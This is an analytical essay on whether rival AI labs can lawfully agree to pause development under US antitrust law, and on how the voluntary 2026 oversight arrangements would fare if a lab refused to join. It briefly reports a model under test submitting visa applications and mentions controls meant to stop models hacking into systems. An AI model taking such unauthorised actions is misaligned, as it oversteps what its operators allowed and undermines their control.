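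## May competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

Anthropic ran little risk under antitrust law when it delayed its next model by six weeks, because it made the decision alone. If it had agreed on the same delay with OpenAI and Google, customers, state governments and the Justice Department could have sued all three. American law lets a firm hold back its own products, but courts are very suspicious of competitors who agree to do so.

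### Why limits on output are hard to defend

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which means weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. The plaintiff must show that harm, and a judge dismissed NSS Labs's claims against the security vendors partly because NSS Labs hadn't shown it.

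A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, so a court condemns them without considering why the firms made them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers, or limit output. Firms that agree to produce less can raise prices without discussing them, as the cartel in d'Aspremont's model did. An AI pause wouldn't create a shortage of chatbots, but customers would wait longer for better ones and might pay the same price in the meantime.

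The Supreme Court allowed for exceptions in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about a college sports association's limits on televised football. The Court applied the rule of reason because teams can't hold a competition without agreeing on some rules, but the association still lost.

Safety is also a difficult defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition produces better results.

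Suppose a one-month pause costs AI customers $100 million in delayed improvements but spares the public an expected $500 million in accidents. An economist might well approve of the pause. A court that followed the engineers' case might count only the $100 million, because by citing the accidents the labs would be arguing that competition itself was too dangerous. The labs might do better to argue that customers buy more AI when they trust it, since that is a benefit to the market.

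Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might treat AI more leniently than engineering because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't party to any sale. But he doubts a lab's lawyers would want to spend years finding out. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the pause.

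### What the research laws protect

Congress passed a law in 1984 to reassure firms that wanted to do research together. It extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, an earlier paper by Felstead, describes three benefits:

- Courts must judge the joint work under the rule of reason.
- A venture or standards body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC can limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. If it caused $40 million in losses, it would owe $40 million instead of $120 million.
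- If it is sued for damages and wins, it may be able to recover its legal fees.

The law doesn't make a venture immune, and it doesn't cover the agreements that worry antitrust officials most. It doesn't protect a venture that divides up a market or restricts how its members market, distribute or provide their products. Members also can't exchange information about prices, costs or sales unless the joint work reasonably requires it.

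Two labs could therefore sign a contract to design a test for dangerous biological knowledge, run it on their models and compare the results. SEMATECH's members did something similar when they tested equipment that all of them would buy. But if the contract also barred either lab from selling a model that failed, the law probably wouldn't protect that clause. The clause wouldn't automatically be illegal, but a court could again treat it as a limit on output.

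Research partners also need a contract to get this protection, so an informal understanding between two labs may not qualify. The 2004 extension protects a standards body while it develops standards, and may not help companies that agree among themselves to stop work.

The European Union also favours joint research, but its reasons don't fit a pause well. In a 2023 regulation that Felstead quotes, the EU expects consumers to benefit from such research through better products, quicker launches or lower prices. A pause would delay products, whether or not it improved safety.

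### Four ways to arrange a pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes how a pause might work. If a test shows that one lab's model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, that lab stops training and deploying the model and similar ones, and doesn't publish related research. The other labs learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models, even if none of those has failed a test. Researchers then study the capability and put safeguards in place, and each lab resumes once it meets set safety thresholds.

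Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme. Felstead's analysis of them shows how much the legal risk depends on what makes the labs stop.

| Version | What makes the labs stop | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because the labs haven't agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs | Considerable, because a court could condemn it per se |
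| Mutual auditor | Each lab's own contract with the same auditor | Lower than for a direct contract, but still real |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

One compromise is a mutual auditor. Each lab promises the auditor, rather than the other labs, that it will stop if a competitor's model fails. One lab's failure would still take another lab's product off the market, so a court might treat the separate contracts as an agreement among the labs. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests that leave no discretion about the result would give the labs at least an arguable case for being judged under the rule of reason.

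That argument would draw on the exception for sports leagues, where competitors have to cooperate for the product to exist. The comparison is weak for AI, since labs already sell models without any joint rule on pausing. It would be more convincing if customers or insurers refused to accept models that hadn't been through a common test.

A lab is legally safer pausing on its own than agreeing with rivals to pause, because a Section 1 case needs an agreement. The same reasoning should also help protect the conditional promises in the labs' safety frameworks. For example, Anthropic has said it will delay a highly capable model in certain circumstances if all its close competitors are careful, but no competitor has to promise anything in return.

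OpenAI's charter contains a more doubtful promise. OpenAI says it will "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that is close to building artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other company would presumably have to consent to the help. The two would then have an agreement that included one of them ceasing to compete. They may never reach such an agreement, because the charter doesn't define a careful project or say exactly when one is close enough.

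### The features that make a pause work

Labs are unlikely to stop for long unless each knows what the others have promised and can check that they are keeping to it. Penalties for breaking the promise also help. Felstead points out that the commitment, notification, verification and penalties that might make a pause work are also evidence of an agreement among competitors. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyer would first ask for the contract and the monitoring reports.

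Price-fixing cartels also need inspections and penalties, so a court that saw rivals checking one another's output and punishing anyone who produced too much would normally take this as a sign of a cartel. If the labs' agreement were illegal per se, running it in public would be no defence, even though cartels rarely operate openly.

The labs might avoid some of the problem by separating verification from commitment. Each could let outside evaluators report how fast it was developing new models, then decide for itself how to respond to the others' reports. Firms that compete repeatedly can cooperate this way without signing anything. Felstead (2025) notes that courts have refused to find a Section 1 violation when competitors merely watch and adjust to one another.

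A pause is much harder to coordinate silently than a price, though. Two petrol stations can see each other's signs, and each has only one number to match. Labs would need to settle which models a pause covered and when it ended, and they could hardly do that without talking. The more they said, the easier it would be for someone to claim they had made an agreement.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four subscribers made that claim on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (another name for xAI) in a federal court in northern California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. Meta, whose chief executive opposed a coordinated slowdown, isn't a defendant.

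The subscribers allege that the companies made most of their agreement in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and the leaders of the other three responded favourably. They say the agreement began to form earlier, citing the July letter that senior employees of several labs signed. They argue that a paid subscription is worth less when the companies agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition.

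Damages could be large even if each customer lost little. If 10 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for six months, their losses would total $60 million, which the court could triple to $180 million.

The subscribers object to a private agreement among the labs to slow down, which their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, considers a danger to safety as well as to competition. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and they accept that the labs may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

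Huamani reports that the companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. A few days earlier, Altman had written in his reply to Amodei that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work. No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported by early December.

The subscribers' case is probably weakest on whether there was an agreement, because the replies to Amodei were too vague to look much like a finished deal. Their case would be stronger if internal messages showed that the companies had privately agreed on terms. The subscribers would also have to show that the agreement changed something, but the training pauses that summer came before it and followed security incidents at the companies concerned.

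Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. The labs now know that customers may sue over public statements, so their lawyers have good reason to keep executives from discussing anything more specific.

### What guidance could settle

Clearer government guidance would remove some of this uncertainty. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 they asked the public whether they should write new ones. The Justice Department listed information sharing and algorithmic pricing among the subjects that might need attention, and asked about joint licensing. The agencies later extended the comment deadline from 24 April to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026).

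Felstead reports that several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety work among AI labs. He wants officials to state in new guidelines when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. In November, antitrust specialists were still calling for guidance on AI safety.

Restoring the old guidelines would do little to protect a pause. They described "safety zones" for collaborations that officials would presume to be lawful. One covered firms with no more than 20% of a market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could take its place. If there were five comparable frontier labs, two could work together because three would remain outside, but a pause needs all five, so it wouldn't qualify.

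A lab could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which officials say how they might respond to a specific plan. This would suit the mutual auditor, because the labs could submit the contracts and change them if officials objected. But neither a letter nor new guidelines would stop customers from suing, and a new administration could take a different view.

### Does a slowdown need an exemption?

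People who argue about an exemption often mean different things by it. In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The case for letting rivals talk about safety is much stronger than the case for letting them decide together how fast to improve their products.

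An exemption for warnings would have a precedent in a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for AI, which would cover information or assistance for preventing or reducing the risks of frontier models. Officials could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The exemption would suit the jailbreak warnings that labs exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, but a promise to stop training probably wouldn't count as assistance.

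*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending the research law to allow a pause. Labs could agree to limit output if they could show that this reduced a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. These conditions would rule out an open-ended agreement to slow progress, which may be what some supporters of pacing most want.

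In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss the companies' call for an exemption as "a ruse". They set out how to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

Most of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many of them wanted guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Others thought the rule of reason could already deal with legitimate cooperation. But one doubted that officials may weigh safety against lost competition at all, and cited the engineers' case. If that is right, the labs can't count on the rule of reason to make a pause lawful.

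The politics are difficult too. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. But by September, Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. Ferguson does not oppose collaboration in general, and in 2024 he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

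A lab may sincerely want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, since the exemption might cover the years before regulation arrives. Still, sceptics of an exemption have the better argument about most of what labs do together now. Joint tests and warnings about jailbreaks are probably legal already, and guidance could reassure nervous lawyers with much less harm to competition. But labs would take a serious legal risk if they signed a binding pause today, however carefully they structured the talks beforehand.

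An exemption would also permit a pause without requiring one, so a lab that didn't want to join could keep going and take the others' customers. A law that required every frontier developer to stop at the same threshold would bind that lab too, and would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, but in June he also thought it the least likely in the near term.

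## Can the AI oversight arrangements of 2026 survive a refusal to join?

No law makes every American lab pause at the same threshold, so oversight in late 2026 depends mostly on arrangements that companies can refuse to join. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, six companies have signed a White House accord, and ten have signed a declaration in Paris. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are involved in all three.

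### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The standards body grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis made in July. He wanted a new American body to test the strongest models before the public could use them. He thought industry would have to provide most of the money, because the tests would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, The Straits Times reported.

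The three labs originally wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the labs were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The group, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

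Nobody has said what the Authority could do to a member that broke its standards. The labs based the plan on FINRA, which can put a broker out of business by expelling it, because federal law requires brokers to belong. An AI lab that lost its membership could keep selling its models. The plan also has no equivalent of the SEC, which supervises FINRA.

The membership is uncertain too. Reports of the plan name only the three founders, and by early December they did not appear to have announced any other members, a chief executive or an opening date. Meta and xAI would be the most important holdouts.

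### What six companies promised the White House

Mark Zuckerberg came up with the White House accord, an industry-wide safety pledge, and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner in late September. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then helped gather support. Zuckerberg seems an unlikely author for such a pledge. He had publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown, and in May he played a key role in lobbying President Trump not to sign an executive order on AI, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

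Trump signed the one-page accord on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which sets out four layers of controls and audits. The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan.

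| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and keep them from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
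| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. The labs will also probably have to choose auditors before the Standards Authority starts certifying them. If the Authority opens in 2027, one of its first jobs may be to decide whether the auditors its own founders have already hired qualify.

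To sign the accord, Zuckerberg had to change his mind less than it might seem. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They set no limit on the pace of development, and no company's duties depend on what another company does. They did agree to meet regularly to update safety standards, but that is much milder coordination than slowing down together. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of the steps in the accord.

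Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed the accord, but neither company signed, and it isn't clear why. Both sell other labs' models as well as their own, so they may have seen the accord as a matter for their suppliers, though Nvidia could have made a similar argument and still joined. Microsoft doesn't seem to object to voluntary pledges in general. It signed the Paris declaration six weeks later. In December it signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that followed a meeting with King Charles, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

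### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions.

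The companies promised outside testing and ways to shut their models down. Macron also wanted them to share warnings about serious incidents. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks a means of enforcement.

A large part of the problem is that the labs have no common risk limits. Suppose outside testers find that two labs' models each help an amateur complete 40% of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. The lab that set its limit at 30% holds its model back, while the lab that set its limit at 60% releases its model. Both have kept their promise to allow outside testing, but the more cautious lab has lost sales.

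### What would it cost to leave?

| | Standards Authority, as planned | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of leaving | Loss of a say in the standards, and some embarrassment | A quarrel with the White House | Bad publicity |
| Would the others notice? | They would see an exit, but perhaps not a skipped test | They would see a missing roadmap, but perhaps not a superficial audit | They would see a withdrawal, but perhaps not neglect |
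| Who could punish it? | Nobody yet | Nobody under the accord itself, though the government has other powers | Nobody |

The White House is the most likely outside backstop for any of these arrangements, but it has sent mixed signals. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that his administration announced no way to enforce it. He also promised on the day of the signing never to stifle the technology's growth.

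A few days later, Trump chose the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman to lead an AI task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). An incident involving Anthropic prompted the task force's first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

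The government could hurt a lab, as the export controls on Claude Fable 5 showed. But it would be a big step to use such powers against a company for leaving an agreement that everyone calls voluntary, and the company might well win in court.

Existing law may be a better backstop when companies make promises and break them. The FTC can act against firms that mislead their customers, and investors can sue over false statements. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, lets the state seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer doesn't follow its own published safety framework. A lab that wrote its accord promises into that framework would make them partly enforceable. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to matter well beyond the state. But these laws give a cautious company a reason to promise less, and they do little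 about a company that never made the promise.

### If a leading lab refused

The accord has already survived two refusals. The six signatories set deadlines without Microsoft and Amazon and lost little by doing so, because a company that hires an auditor loses few customers to one that hasn't. The Standards Authority would be more vulnerable to a refusal, because testing before release can delay its members.

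Suppose the Authority opens with three members, and a fourth lab of similar size refuses to join. Each lab releases four models a year, and testing delays every release by a member by a month. Each delay costs the member $100 million in sales, and half of those sales go to the fourth lab.

Each member then loses $400 million a year. The fourth lab gains $600 million from the three members and avoids losing $400 million itself, so refusing is worth $1 billion a year to it. The members would see this because a refusal is public. Their executives would probably start asking for shorter tests, and the Authority could keep all three members while its standards became too weak to matter.

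Customers could change the result. With annual sales of $20 billion, the fourth lab would lose its whole advantage if buyers responsible for 5% of those sales insisted on a certificate from the Authority. A few government departments, banks and insurers might be enough. They are less likely to insist if the fourth lab has the best model, which is one reason a refusal by a leading lab would do more damage than one by a lab that is behind.

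The members could also reduce the gain from refusing by making the tests faster. A two-week delay would roughly halve that gain. Or they could penalise the fourth lab themselves, for example by agreeing not to buy from companies that use its models, but such a boycott would probably break antitrust law.

### Is it worth starting with a few willing firms?

Three labs can agree on a test much faster than ten companies and six governments can, and they can find out what works before anyone writes it into law. FINRA's predecessor was also voluntary for decades before Congress made nearly every broker join. Zuckerberg made a similar case for the White House accord, telling reporters it was "a start".

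A partial pool can reduce risk even if it never grows. Suppose each of four labs has a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, and the Authority's tests would halve that chance. The expected number of accidents across the four labs is then 0.08 a year without the tests, 0.05 if three labs join, and 0.04 if all four join. A pool of three therefore achieves three-quarters of the reduction that a pool of four would.

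This assumes that the fourth lab is no more dangerous than the others and doesn't change its behaviour. If it rushes to take advantage of the members' delays and its risk rises to 5%, the total is back to 0.08, and the members will have run the tests without making the public any safer. Starting small therefore makes most sense if the missing firm is reasonably careful anyway, or if members can make the tests quick enough that the firm gains little by rushing.

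A small pool could also ease the pressure on lawmakers to act while doing little itself. Responsible Care may have eased outside pressure on chemical companies that polluted more than their peers. The accord's signatories acknowledged that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation, and that Johnson said earlier ideas for it were obsolete and consensus was elusive.

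### Would the incumbents shut out open-weight developers?

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. Its developer can't withdraw it if it later fails a test, because other people already have copies. A standard that required every developer to be able to shut a model down after release would be fairly easy to meet for OpenAI and Anthropic, which run their main models on servers they control, but impossible for a company that publishes its models' weights.

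Testing costs could have a similar effect. If testing each model cost $10 million, testing one would take 0.1% of a lab's annual revenue of $10 billion, but 10% of a smaller company's revenue of $100 million.

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them". Gomez competes with these labs, so he has his own reasons to oppose their rules. But two months later Cohere signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which supports his claim that he doesn't object to safety commitments as such.

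Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both publish open-weight models, signed too. They presumably take the promise of a shutdown mechanism to cover only the systems they run themselves. If the Standards Authority adopted a stricter reading, it would exclude some of the companies most willing to make public commitments.

The incumbents have a reasonable argument for treating open-weight models differently. A model that nobody can recall should probably pass a harder test before release. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are badly placed to decide how much harder, since every open-weight model they keep off the market is one less competitor. They could make their standards more credible by giving open-weight developers some votes and publishing the reason for any rule that treats those developers differently. The Authority could also charge for tests in proportion to revenue, which would deal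 with most of the cost problem.

### Should the industry police itself?

Some critics object to the whole approach. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs will reduce the harm. Bill Gates has also said self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

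The accord also has defenders outside the industry. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan thinks it balances regulation against the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves some questions unanswered.

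An internal team may not be enough. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company ignored them. The accord's board committees are a sensible response, because they would receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors. Philadelphia Electric's directors had no such channel when INPO was warning their executives about Peach Bottom.

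A committee can still fail if the directors depend on the person they are supposed to check. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, for example, so he could replace directors who pressed him too hard. The companies also haven't promised to publish an unfavorable audit or send it to the government.

The labs know more than anyone else about testing their models, so it makes sense for them to help design the tests and pay for them. It makes much less sense for them to decide what happens when one of their own models fails. Their original plan for a standards body with federal oversight was better in this respect than their current plan.
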